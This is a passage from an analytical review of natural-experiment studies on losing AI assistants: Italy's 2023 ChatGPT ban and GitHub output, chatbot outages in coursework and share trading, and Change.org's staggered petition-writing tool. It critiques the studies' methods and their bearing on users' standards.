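Kreitmeir and Raschky then split the users by experience. Among the roughly half who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, the chance of output rose by 1.9 percentage points, a relative increase of about 8% on an average of 23.4%. The rise was largest two days into the working week and then shrank. Users with older accounts showed no clear change in output and closed fewer issues. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that ChatGPT had been making less experienced programmers less productive. They cite an earlier study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong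 and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

The evidence for the rise in output is weak. The rise is significant only at the 10% level, and the p-value increases to 0.18 once Kreitmeir and Raschky adjust for the number of outcomes they tested. They also ran the same comparison for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no ban, and the estimate for newer accounts was +1.6 points, nearly as large as during the ban. That estimate came from a smaller sample and was not significant, but it suggests that Italian programmers may be a little more active than their neighbours before Easter. The main result holds when any one comparison country, including Spain, is dropped, but this check cannot rule out an Easter pattern within Italy.

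The finding of no overall effect also depends on a choice in the regression. Kreitmeir and Raschky add a separate straight-line trend for Italy and for the comparison countries to the equation:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \beta\,(D_i \times Post_t) + \sigma_d\,t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The term $\sigma_d\,t$ lets activity in Italy rise or fall steadily relative to the other countries for reasons unrelated to the ban. Eight days of data contain very little information about such a trend, though including the term is sensible when the data cover months. Without it, output rises by 1.2 points (standard error 0.4), or about 5%, across all users, and the fall in closed issues disappears. The rise among newer accounts barely changes.

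### The merge ratio

The result most obviously related to standards concerns merged pull requests. Among newer accounts, what Kreitmeir and Raschky call the merge ratio rose by 0.0118, a 46% increase on the average of 0.0258. This result remains highly significant after correction for multiple outcomes. One natural interpretation is that maintainers were much more willing to accept the code these programmers wrote without ChatGPT.

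But the merge ratio must count as zero on the many days when none of a user's pull requests closed, so it isn't an ordinary acceptance rate. Kreitmeir and Raschky define it as the number of merged pull requests divided by the number closed. If its average of 0.0258 were the share of pull requests accepted, maintainers would be turning down 97% of them. The average is almost the same as the share of days on which a newer user had any pull request merged (0.0265), and that share also rose by 0.0118.

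If a programmer has one pull request merged in ten working days and none turned down, the ratio is 1 on that day and 0 on the other nine, so it averages 0.1. Two merges on separate days in the next ten would double the average to 0.2, even though maintainers accepted everything in both periods. A rise in this ratio therefore mostly means that merges became more frequent. Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried a ratio based on the pull requests that users opened. For newer accounts it rose by 0.0037 (standard error 0.0024), which is not statistically significant.

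When Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the comparison as if the ban had started a week early, the merge ratio of newer accounts fell by 0.0061 in Italy relative to the other countries (p < 0.1). The week used as the "before" period was therefore somewhat poor for merges in Italy, and a return to normal could account for about half of the later rise. Some of the pull requests merged in the first days of the ban must also have been opened before it, when the developers who wrote them still had ChatGPT.

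### Four months of activity

Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before the ban began to four weeks after it ended. To make the groups more alike, they matched Italian users to French and Portuguese users with similar profiles, activity and programming languages before the ban. They measured productivity as the weekly total of commits (saved changes to code), pull requests and new projects. Commits make up about 90% of this total in Italy.

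They use a Poisson regression, a model for counts in which effects are proportional. Leaving out their control for public holidays, it is

$$E[Y_{it}] = \exp\big(\alpha_i + \phi_t + \beta_1\,(D_i \times Ban_t) + \beta_2\,(D_i \times After_t)\big)$$

so $e^{\beta_1}$ is the ratio of actual activity during the ban to what it would have been without one. They estimate this ratio at 0.936, a fall of 6.4%. After ChatGPT returned the ratio was 0.993, practically back to normal.

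Productivity dropped by 15.2% among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, and did not change significantly among other users. In the four weeks after the ban, novices' productivity was still 8.5% below its earlier level relative to the comparison countries. Bonabi and colleagues interpret this as a lasting disruption to novices' work. But Italian novices may have been becoming less active for another reason, for example because many were students with a different academic calendar. Bonabi and colleagues report weekly estimates for all users but not for novices separately, so readers can't see whether the novices' decline began before the ban.

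Users in Italy took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Reviews, reported issues and discussions showed no clear change during the ban but were 9.6% above their earlier level afterwards. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for helping others, but this doesn't easily explain why such activity didn't clearly fall during the ban.

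The weekly estimates indicate roughly how much activity in Italy varied without a ban. Relative to the last week before the ban, the productivity ratio was 1.06 and 1.07 in the first two weeks of the study, then stayed between 0.99 and 1.03 until the ban. During the ban it was 0.92, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.93. All four are below 1, which supports the conclusion that programmers lost some output. But part of the 6.4% fall comes from the high figures in early February. Compared with only the last four weeks before the ban, the average fall is about 4%.

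### Why the studies disagree

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period for the main result | Two working days before, two after | Four working days before, four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
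| Main outcome | Any release that day | Any output that day | Number of commits, pull requests and new projects a week |
| Main result | Releases down by about half among users with an organisation | No clear effect overall | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | No clear effect on releases | Output up about 8% | Output down 15.2% |

The 2023 result is fairly easy to reconcile with the others, because releases are a tiny part of what programmers do and could drop for two days without much effect on broader measures. The 2024 and 2025 results for less experienced users are harder to reconcile with each other because they have opposite signs.

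Bonabi and colleagues suggest that a few days is too short to capture effects on software development, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But when they restricted their own data to the first week of the ban, productivity fell by 8.7%, more than over the whole four weeks. So the short window can't explain why Kreitmeir and Raschky found a rise among newer accounts in the same week.

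The studies' different definitions of a novice also cannot by themselves reconcile the results. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group is half of their users, including some who had been on GitHub for six years, while Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the newest quarter. Both results could be right if the newest users lost output and those with slightly older accounts gained a lot. However, Bonabi and colleagues estimate that the middle half of their users lost 5% of their output, which is not statistically significant but does not suggest a large gain.

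The choice of outcome may explain more. Suppose a novice normally saves ten changes on Monday, with ChatGPT's help, and none on Tuesday. Without ChatGPT, the novice works more slowly and saves three changes each day. Kreitmeir and Raschky would record an increase, because active days rise from one to two, while Bonabi and colleagues would record a decrease, because changes fall from ten to six. Kreitmeir and Raschky also repeated their analysis with the number of actions and again found a rise for newer accounts, but they used logarithms, which reduce the influence of very active people. A few such people can strongly affect the results in Bonabi and colleagues' data, where the standard deviation of weekly productivity is about three times the average. Perhaps the most prolific novices lost output while occasional ones became active on more days, but neither study tests this.

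The models also rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky assume that, apart from the straight-line trends, activity would have changed by the same number of percentage points in each country, while Bonabi and colleagues assume it would have changed by the same proportion. The countries started at similar levels, with average productivity only about 10% higher in Italy, so this difference probably matters less than the choice of outcome.

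Every estimate comes from a ban in a single country. All three analyses calculate their standard errors as if each programmer were independent evidence, but anything else that happened in Italy that week would have affected many programmers at once. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than reported.

Bonabi and colleagues have stronger evidence on output, because eight weeks of earlier data show normal variation much better than four days do. A modest loss of output during the ban is plausible. The claim that newer programmers did better without ChatGPT looks weak, given the Easter comparison, but running each study's method on the other's data would be a direct test.

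A fourth study of the ban used share prices. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI fell about 9% behind shares in less exposed ones. That is a large gap for a block that could end within weeks, and companies in different industries may have diverged for other reasons. Share prices also reflect what investors expected companies to earn, so they are weak evidence of the quality of work that people were willing to accept.

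### Getting round the block

Many Italians tried to keep using ChatGPT. In both versions of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky look at Google searches for VPNs and the number of people using Tor, a free network that hides where its users are. They use data from the other EU countries to predict what Italy's figures would have been without the ban, then compare the predictions with the actual figures.

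On Monday 3 April, Google's 100-point index of Italian searches for VPNs was 52.2 points higher than predicted. The index is scaled separately for each country and measures relative search interest, not the share of people searching. The excess shrank over the following days and averaged 20.6 points for the working week.

Ordinary Tor connections barely changed (+0.6%, p = 0.86). But about 9.4% more people than predicted connected through Tor bridges over the week (p = 0.04). Bridges are unlisted entry points that are harder for websites and firewalls to recognise. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people chose them because ChatGPT might have refused ordinary Tor connections.

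These figures show that people looked for a way around the block and that some used one. They can't show how many ChatGPT users succeeded, because Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use and the figures cover all internet users, not just programmers. Searches may have declined after Monday because people had installed a VPN or because they had given up. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so the block may have worked better at work than at home.

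Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs can't have distorted their results much, because the estimate for the first week, when few people would have had time to install one, was close to the estimate for the whole ban. But VPN searches peaked on the first working day, and setting up a VPN takes minutes, so a programmer who wanted to keep using ChatGPT could easily have done so for most of that week.

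All these researchers treat their estimates as a lower bound, since people who kept using ChatGPT dilute the difference between the countries. That is right if getting round the block takes no time or effort. But Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the missing releases in 2023 to the time programmers spent getting round it. In that case, some output was lost because programmers were looking for a VPN, and it would have been lost even if ChatGPT had never helped anyone write code. A study of standards faces the same problem, because people who have spent a frustrating morning trying to reach a chatbot may judge its answers differently for that reason alone.

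### Merged code and programmers' standards

If the ban did cause the rise in merged pull requests among newer Italian accounts, these programmers may have become more careful. Without a chatbot to produce a quick fix, they may have expected more of their code before submitting it, which would mean that using ChatGPT had kept their standard down. The threshold model represents this higher standard as a rise in $r$.

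The same rise could occur without any change in users' standards. If ChatGPT's code contained faults that users overlooked, they would have submitted work that seemed good enough to them but that maintainers rejected. Without ChatGPT, those faults would disappear and maintainers would accept more of the users' work, even though users judged it as before. This is close to Kreitmeir and Raschky's own interpretation, and it implies that users had misjudged the quality of their code, not that they had been content with bad code.

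Programmers may also have changed what they worked on, but Kreitmeir and Raschky found no switch to easier issues. The merged pull requests of newer accounts also added more lines of code, which counts against the idea that people had turned to trivial fixes. But these are crude measures of difficulty, since a long change can be routine.

Longer working hours are another possible explanation. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that changes in working hours do not explain their results, because activity was spread over the day in the same way before and during the ban. However, they also estimate that the time between a newer user's first and last action of the day increased by about eight minutes, on an average of 51. This could mean that these users worked longer or just that they had more activity to record. If they worked longer, they could have had more code merged without becoming stricter.

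The number of pull requests people opened could help separate these explanations. A programmer who becomes stricter should hold back some work that would previously have seemed good enough, and so open fewer pull requests, at least at first. Among newer accounts, the share of days with a new pull request rose by 0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.4). This doesn't support the idea of a higher standard, but it doesn't rule it out, since someone who works more can open as many pull requests as before while rejecting more of their own drafts.

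Some of the maintainers who decided on these merges were also in Italy and lost ChatGPT the same day. If they had used it to review code, losing it might have made them slower, stricter or more lenient. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis within individual projects that had users in both Italy and the comparison countries, and merges by newer Italian accounts still increased. This makes differences between projects a less likely explanation, but Italian maintainers may still mostly review Italian colleagues' work.

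Researchers could learn more about the ban from GitHub's records by counting how often programmers revised a pull request before submitting it, or by measuring how soon merged code needed a repair. Fewer repairs with the same amount of revision would suggest less faulty code, and more revision would suggest greater care. Neither would measure the programmers' threshold for acceptable work, because nobody knows what they thought of the drafts they discarded. The Chatbot Arena votes can't fill this gap, since Chen and colleagues' data begin in May 2023, just after ChatGPT returned to Italy. None of the studies of the ban asked people in Italy to judge the same piece of work before and after they lost ChatGPT.

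## Chatbot outages

Unlike Italy's ban, outages recur, so a study can combine many of them, with different dates and causes, and one unusual week affects the results much less. But most outages last only minutes or hours, and users can wait for the chatbot to come back or open another one.

### From status pages to data

AI companies list their outages on public status pages, usually with start and end times. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) analyses outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and its data are public. Researchers match outage times to what people were doing, then compare hours with an outage to similar hours without one.

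On 20 March 2023, the day of the data leak that led to Italy's ban, ChatGPT had an outage from 12:41 to 22:54 New York time. Xiaoxue He's study of share trading, *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), covers the outage until the stock market closed at 16:00, a span of 40 five-minute intervals. It compares them with the same intervals on the five previous trading days, except 15 March, when ChatGPT had another outage. Using the same times of day removes the market's daily rhythm from the comparison.

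The official outage times are approximate. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that a ChatGPT fault on 3 September 2026 began at about 10:43 New York time, while Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that OpenAI logged it at 10:58. Complaints on Downdetector, a site where users report problems, also rose before the official entries appeared.

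An outage may also be partial. During GitHub Copilot's outage on 13 January 2026, the error rate averaged 18% and peaked at 100% (GitHub, 2026). A study based on the official outage times would count everyone as having lost access throughout, including people whose requests succeeded, and so would usually underestimate the effect of losing access. A log of each person's failed requests would avoid this problem.

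### Outages during coursework

Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, used outages to estimate how relying on ChatGPT affected learning. They followed 113 students in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. Each student had 55 or 65 homework questions on a website that graded every submission immediately. Students could submit as often as they liked, and only the last submission counted.

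Nobody recorded who used ChatGPT, so the researchers had ChatGPT answer each question 50 times and measured how closely a student's final code resembled the nearest of these answers, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). In an ordinary regression, a final answer identical to ChatGPT's was associated with a grade 0.18 higher on that question (grades also run from 0 to 1) and 0.02 lower on later questions. But a student may turn to ChatGPT because the course has become too hard, and would then get worse grades later with or without it.

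To get round this, Lehmann and colleagues used outages as an instrument, meaning an outside source of variation in use that affects grades only through use. They counted the seconds of ChatGPT outage between a student's first and last submission to a question. If someone worked from 9:00 to 11:00 and ChatGPT was down from 9:30 to 10:00, the count is 1,800. The analysis then has two stages. In simplified form:

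$$U_{iq} = \gamma\,O_{iq} + \lambda\,T_{iq} + c_i + c_q + u_{iq}$$

$$G_{iq} = \beta\,\hat{U}_{iq} + \mu\,T_{iq} + d_i + d_q + \varepsilon_{iq}$$

$U_{iq}$ is the similarity of student $i$'s answer to ChatGPT's on question $q$, $O_{iq}$ is the number of seconds of outage, $T_{iq}$ is the time between first and last submission, and $G_{iq}$ is the grade. $c_i$, $c_q$, $d_i$ and $d_q$ are fixed effects for students and questions. The first stage predicts use from outages, and the second relates grades to this predicted use, $\hat{U}_{iq}$. Because students don't decide when ChatGPT fails, predicted use should not reflect their own reasons for using it. With a single instrument, the estimate is the effect of outages on grades divided by their effect on use, as in the example of the ban. Lehmann and colleagues estimate the effects of current and past use together, with current and past outages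 as the instruments.

The study needs to control for time taken because people who work longer run into more outages. If ChatGPT is down 5% of the time, a student who finishes a question in one hour can expect 3 minutes of outage, and one who struggles with it for ten hours can expect 30. Outages would then be correlated with low grades even if nobody used ChatGPT. The first stage has a similar problem. Someone who pastes in a correct answer from ChatGPT may need only one submission, which leaves no time for an outage to overlap. Outages would then appear to reduce ChatGPT use even if they stopped nobody from using it. With the control, the study compares answers that took equally long, only some of which coincided with an outage.

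But the outage itself may have made answers take longer. Suppose a question takes a student one hour with ChatGPT and two without it. If the student answers it during an outage, the study compares it with questions that took two hours while ChatGPT was working, which were probably harder for the student. A control that an outage can't change, such as the student's usual speed on earlier questions, would be safer.

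In the first stage, outages made students' answers less similar to ChatGPT's (p = 0.005), and past outages did the same for past answers (p = 0.002). In the second stage, using ChatGPT had no clear effect on the grade for the current question. Each earlier answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered grades on later questions by 0.06 (standard error 0.02), three times the estimate from an ordinary regression. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that students who let ChatGPT do their exercises learned less.

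The direction of the estimated effect is plausible, but its size is doubtful. A student whose code was 0.14 closer to ChatGPT's (one standard deviation) on each of thirty questions would lose 0.25 on later grades, when the average grade was 0.95. The first-stage p-values correspond to F-statistics of about 8 and 10. Economists often want at least 10, because small flaws in an instrument have a large effect on the result when the instrument barely changes the behavior being studied.

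The outage totals also look strange. The largest for any student is 827,092 seconds, or about 13,800 minutes, but the largest total for time taken is only 7,153 minutes. An outage can't overlap with someone's work for longer than the work lasted, so either the study counted simultaneous incidents more than once or one of the measures contains an error.

Grades measure what students could do rather than what they would accept, but the same website also recorded when students stopped trying to improve their grade, which is closer to a measure of their standards. Students saw their grade after each attempt and could try again, so those who stopped below full marks had either accepted that grade or given up on improving it. Researchers could check whether students stopped at lower grades during outages, and after how many attempts. The number of attempts matters because a student who stops at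 0.8 after two has probably accepted that grade, while one who stops there after twenty may be stuck.

### Outages and share trading

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) examined eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023 and found that investors traded fewer US shares during them. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where they did the research, give different figures for the drop. Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at about 6% of average volume, and Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10%.

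The fall began only about 30 minutes into an outage. Chong takes this to suggest that investors used ChatGPT to interpret information, not to place trades. The fall was also larger for companies that had published news just before or during the outage, when there was more to interpret. Because of the delay, a study of standards that questions users in the first few minutes of an outage may miss an effect.

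The later study by He covers only private investors and uses 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, which lasted between 16 and 390 minutes. The investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The 1.56 million observations come from only 21 events, which the standard errors allow for by treating each trading day as a unit. The t-statistics are −2.30 and −2.40, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence.

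As a check, the study includes a test that treats each outage as if it had happened a day earlier. The effect should then be zero, and neither estimate was statistically significant. But their t-statistics were −1.34 and −1.64, so trading may already have been a little low the day before. All the comparison days also come before the outage, so a gradual decline in trading would look like an effect. Adding comparison days after the outage would cancel out a steady trend.

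Trading volume can fall for many reasons, so a change in what people trade is better evidence that they were using ChatGPT. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which private investors' trades began to follow an AI's assessment of market sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, but stopped following it during outages.

Lu, Xu and Vulicevic extend the design to three providers in *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (2026). According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026), they use outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separate severe outages at one provider from outages at several. They select outages that coincide with company news and continue past the market's close, then compare the companies' share performance with that of similar shares. Separating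 the two kinds is useful because investors can avoid an outage at one provider by switching to another.

These studies give good evidence that enough investors used ChatGPT for outages to affect the market, but much less evidence about how well they used it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that share prices reflect companies' true value better in the long run when investors have ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also reports signs that prices absorb information more slowly during outages. But another researcher, He, concludes that ChatGPT makes private investors overreact together, citing as evidence that the price changes after they sell tend to reverse within days, and less so during outages.

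These results don't measure investors' standards, because an investor who trades less without ChatGPT may want better evidence before buying or may just not have read the news yet. The study used market totals and had no data on individual accounts, so it can't distinguish these cases.

### Whether outages are random

All these studies depend on outages being unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. From OpenAI's reports, He identified the causes of 11 of the 21 outages, including software bugs, database problems and a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre. None of these causes had a plausible connection with the stock market. The causes of the other ten are unknown. Even a purely technical failure may be more likely, or last longer, when many people are using the chatbot.

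User demand can affect outages, and OpenAI's incident reports give examples. OpenAI's *Increased errors for ChatGPT* describes a database failure, after which the servers that handle web requests ran short of capacity. Engineers believed at the time that users were adding to the load by retrying failed requests. If they were right, the people most eager to use ChatGPT helped prolong the outage.

An outage can also affect free and paying users differently. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) explains that a faulty internal experiment overloaded the system on 19 February 2025. OpenAI temporarily blocked free users' traffic to stabilise it, and service for paying users gradually recovered as capacity returned. Paying users probably rely on ChatGPT more, so comparing people who lost access with people who kept it would partly compare light users with heavy ones.

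Other outages are closer to random. On 3 and 4 June 2024, ChatGPT failed twice for free, paid and business users. A surge of traffic had overwhelmed a database, but OpenAI (2024) attributes the surge to its own connection software, not to users. Researchers could classify outages by cause and by who was affected before looking at results, then check whether outages like these produce the same results as the rest.

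Outages caused by high demand are a particular problem for a study of standards. Suppose ChatGPT fails more often in weeks when many students have deadlines. Students in a hurry accept rougher work, so the outage would appear to have lowered their standards. Comparing with the same hours a week earlier would not remove this error, because the deadlines were further away then. In the trading studies, demand may instead make the effect of an outage look too small. Important news makes people both trade more and ask ChatGPT more questions. If the extra questions cause an outage, the unusually high trading would hide some of the fall in trading that the outage causes.

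New models can cause a similar problem. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla, which owns Downdetector, analyzed complaints on the site and found that disruptions to Claude clustered around surges in demand and new model releases. People who have just tried a better model may judge other models more harshly, whether or not the new one then goes down.

Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily complaints. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for 2, but these counts are not a reliable comparison of how often the two services failed. Claude had almost no complaints in early 2025, and if its median includes those months, growth in its user base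 would make the threshold easier to cross. ChatGPT typically gets more than a thousand complaints a day, so it takes a huge failure to multiply them by ten.

Notebookcheck calculated that ChatGPT was unavailable for about 8 hours in the 90 days to early September 2026, and Claude's website for about 13. Earlier in the year, programmers who build on Claude had roughly 20 hours of disruption in 90 days, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026).

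Even frequent users lose little time to outages. If ChatGPT is available 99.64% of the time and outages are spread evenly over the day, someone who uses it for four hours on each of sixty working days would be without it for about 52 minutes in total. Frequent small failures also make it harder to find hours without problems to compare with outages. Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem* notes that OpenAI reported problems with ChatGPT on every business day of one week in August 2025.

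### Switching to another assistant

In early 2023, most people who lost access to ChatGPT had few good alternatives. Now they can open Claude or Gemini, so a ChatGPT outage may hardly change how much they use assistants. Lee quotes Cheng as saying that large financial institutions usually have several such tools. He regards the 5.6% fall in trading as a lower bound on the effect of having AI at all, because some investors probably switched to another tool.

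Switching to another chatbot weakens the effect and also makes a change in users' standards harder to identify. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini gets different answers, and may reject more of them because they are worse or in an unfamiliar style, even if the person's standards haven't changed. Having everyone judge the same prepared answers avoids this problem, but someone who switched has still not gone without an assistant.

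When several companies have outages at once, people have fewer other chatbots to switch to. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculates that the three were down together for 93 minutes. The overlap is 78 minutes if ChatGPT's outage is counted from when OpenAI logged it. Google reported no outage of Gemini, though some users complained of errors, so most people could still have used a chatbot.

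Nobody has established a common cause. SpaceX, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to the partners who use its computers. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, so the same failure may have affected Claude. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error. But ITPro mentions speculation that people who lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If so, users looking for a substitute partly caused an outage that seemed ideal for research. A similar suspicion arose in June 2024, when several rivals had problems during a ChatGPT outage and DailyAI (2024) reported a 60% jump in searches for alternatives.

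### What people accept in the moment

The most direct evidence on standards comes from people who gave up assistants on purpose. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to go without assistants for four working days. Participants filled in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

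Participants became more willing to accept lower-quality work from themselves. One graduate student, who always had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided during the study that they didn't have to be perfect. That would suggest that using ChatGPT had kept her standards high.

But the student's idea of a good email may not have changed. Correcting her English took much more effort without ChatGPT, so it made sense to stop earlier. In the threshold model this is still a fall in $r$, but it may last only as long as correcting her English takes extra effort. We can learn little from it about whether months of using ChatGPT had changed what she expects of her writing.

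Some participants also abandoned tasks or postponed them, and the same student put things off until the study was over. People may do this in an outage too, especially if they expect it to end soon, and the work they still finish would then be unrepresentative. If they postpone the demanding tasks, the rest may look careless only because it matters less. Studies that examine people's own work should therefore also record what they left undone. Asking people to judge prepared work avoids this problem.

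Studies that ask people to give up AI also have trouble recruiting. One of the ten participants said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that more and more programmers were refusing to join a productivity experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. It believes their absence probably made AI look less useful than it was. An outage also affects people who wouldn't volunteer to go without an assistant, and it can come in weeks when they need it most.

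Researchers could recruit people who agree to answer occasional questions, without asking them to give up chatbots. A browser extension could detect when a participant's requests to a chatbot start failing, wait half an hour, and show a prepared email or piece of code with the question "would you send this as it stands?" It would show the same person similar items with the same question at the same time of day on ordinary days before and after the outage. If each item appeared equally often during outages and on ordinary days, differences between the items would not distort the comparison. The extension should also record whether the person had switched to another chatbot.

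This design compares each participant only with themselves. Repeating the test over many outages matters more than recruiting a very large group, because a thousand people who lose ChatGPT on the same morning also share that morning's news and deadlines.

Outages are suited to testing whether people accept different work while an assistant is unavailable. On Chatbot Arena, seeing a strong model didn't make voters harsher in their next vote, so standards for AI answers may not react much to a single experience. People's standards for their own work could still change within the hour, because improving it suddenly takes more effort without the assistant. If standards drift over months of use, a two-hour outage is far too short to reverse the drift, so finding no change during one would not be evidence against it.

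## Staggered launches across countries

If an assistant changes people's standards over months of use, those standards may not change back during a ban or an outage, so researchers could miss the effect. A staggered launch avoids this problem. When a company releases a tool in one country before another, researchers can measure the standards of people in the first country before they use it, then track them until it launches in the second. That gap is often months long, so even a slow change has time to appear.

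A measurement taken before a launch is a true baseline only if people haven't already used a similar product. Almost no one had when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it opened in most countries on the same day. Later launches mostly gave people a second or third assistant, or added one to a website they already used.

### The Change.org study

Change.org is a site where anyone can publish a petition and collect signatures. In 2023 it added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that writes a whole petition from a short description of the cause. The tool opened fully in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October, but in Australia only in late December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this delay to estimate the tool's effects. Two Change.org employees told them that internal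 logistics caused the delay. Such a cause is close to ideal for a natural experiment because it has no obvious connection to how Australians write petitions.

The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024. Their main comparison uses about 279,000 of these, all in English and from the four countries. It covers the 65 weeks before anyone had the tool and the 11 weeks when only Australians lacked it.

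| Measure | Before the tool | Effect of access | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | +47 to +60 |
| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 grades | +1.1 to +1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions (maximum 1) | 0.240 | +0.056 | +0.049 to +0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

Petitions became longer, harder to read and more alike, but they did not attract more comments. The share that reached ten signatures fell by 5.3 percentage points. That fall is statistically significant in the main analysis but not when Corpus and colleagues cluster the standard errors by country. With only four countries, neither calculation is very reliable.

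The evidence that the tool changed the texts is strong. Fewer than 1% of petition titles contained the word "implement" before the tool was introduced. The share jumped to 4–5% in October in the three countries that got the tool first, and around December in Australia. When Corpus and colleagues extended the comparison to the end of December, the differences in style disappeared in the last two weeks, when Australians were probably getting the tool. It is hard to think of another cause that would have followed the same timetable.

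To estimate how many people used the tool, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise petitions written with it. In the week of 11 December it flagged 67.9% of petitions in the three countries and 27.7% in Australia, a gap of about 40 percentage points. Some of the flagged Australian petitions must be false positives, since the classifier also flagged 8.8% of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But many Australian petitioners had probably used ChatGPT. The study therefore compares people who had a writing tool built into the site with people who had to go elsewhere for one.

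From April to September 2023, Change.org tested the tool on some users in the three countries and experimented with its instructions. Corpus and colleagues leave out these 26 weeks because they can't tell who had access. This is reasonable, but it leaves a half-year gap between the "before" and "after" periods, when ChatGPT may have spread faster in some of the countries than in others. Some people in the "after" period had also been using the tool for months. A study of standards would have to take its first measurement before April, not just before the full launch in October.

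**The choice of comparison country.** Before the test period, trends in Australia were similar to those in the other three countries, and a pretend launch in October 2022 produced no significant effects. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends were too different for an ordinary comparison. Corpus and colleagues included them by using synthetic control, which builds a comparison country from a weighted average of real ones. For Canada, the average might be 70% Australia, 20% New Zealand and 10% India. Software picks the weights that best reproduce Canada's figures from before the tool arrived, and the same average is then used to estimate what Canada's later figures would have been without the tool. The results were similar in direction and size, which is reassuring, although the method had only three countries to draw on.

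### What publishing a petition shows about the writer

A published petition puts only an upper limit on its writer's standard, because the writer might also have accepted a worse one. Suppose a writer without the tool revises a petition until it scores 50 out of 100. The tool then offers a draft that scores 65, and the writer publishes it. The writer would have done so with a standard of 40, 50 or 60, so we can't tell from the 15-point rise in published quality whether the standard has changed.

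A writer who used to revise a petition until it scored 75, and who now publishes the tool's draft at 65, has accepted a worse petition. Even this could be a response to effort rather than a lower standard, since the draft takes the writer no work and raising it to 75 still takes an hour.

The published petitions improved in some respects. Fourteen graduate students rated 417 of them on a five-point scale. Average writing quality was 2.73 before the tool and 3.43 with it, and persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12. These before-and-after figures have no comparison country, so some of the improvement could come from people using ChatGPT outside the site.

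Writers may also have settled for vaguer petitions. Titles became slightly less concrete, and the share of petitions that named a decision-maker, such as a minister or a company, fell from 21% to 11%. A petition addressed to nobody seems less carefully thought out. But these are before-and-after figures too, and Change.org may have changed the form that asks for the name.

A different set of people could have started writing petitions once the tool made it easy. Corpus and colleagues therefore looked at 4,611 people in the three countries who had written two petitions at least six months apart. Those who gained access in between wrote second petitions 39% longer than their first. The increase was about 6% among people who had the tool for neither petition and 7% among those who had it for both, so new arrivals can't be the whole explanation. The weekly number of petition writers also stayed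 within its expected range, whereas it might have risen if the tool had made people content to publish petitions they would previously have abandoned.

Researchers could learn more about standards from Change.org's logs than from the published texts, because the logs could show how often writers ask for another draft, how much they edit the drafts and how often they give up. They could also show the same few drafts to people in both countries, before and after the launch, and ask whether they would publish them under their own names.

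### What the flat response shows about readers

Among the 203 rated petitions from before the tool, each extra point of writing quality went with about 1.5 times the odds of getting a comment. If that relationship had held, a 0.7-point rise in quality would have lifted the share of petitions with a comment from 35% to about 42%. The actual estimate is a fall of 2.5 percentage points, and the top of the interval is a rise of only 1.3. The relationship is uncertain because it comes from so few petitions, but the lack of improvement still needs an explanation.

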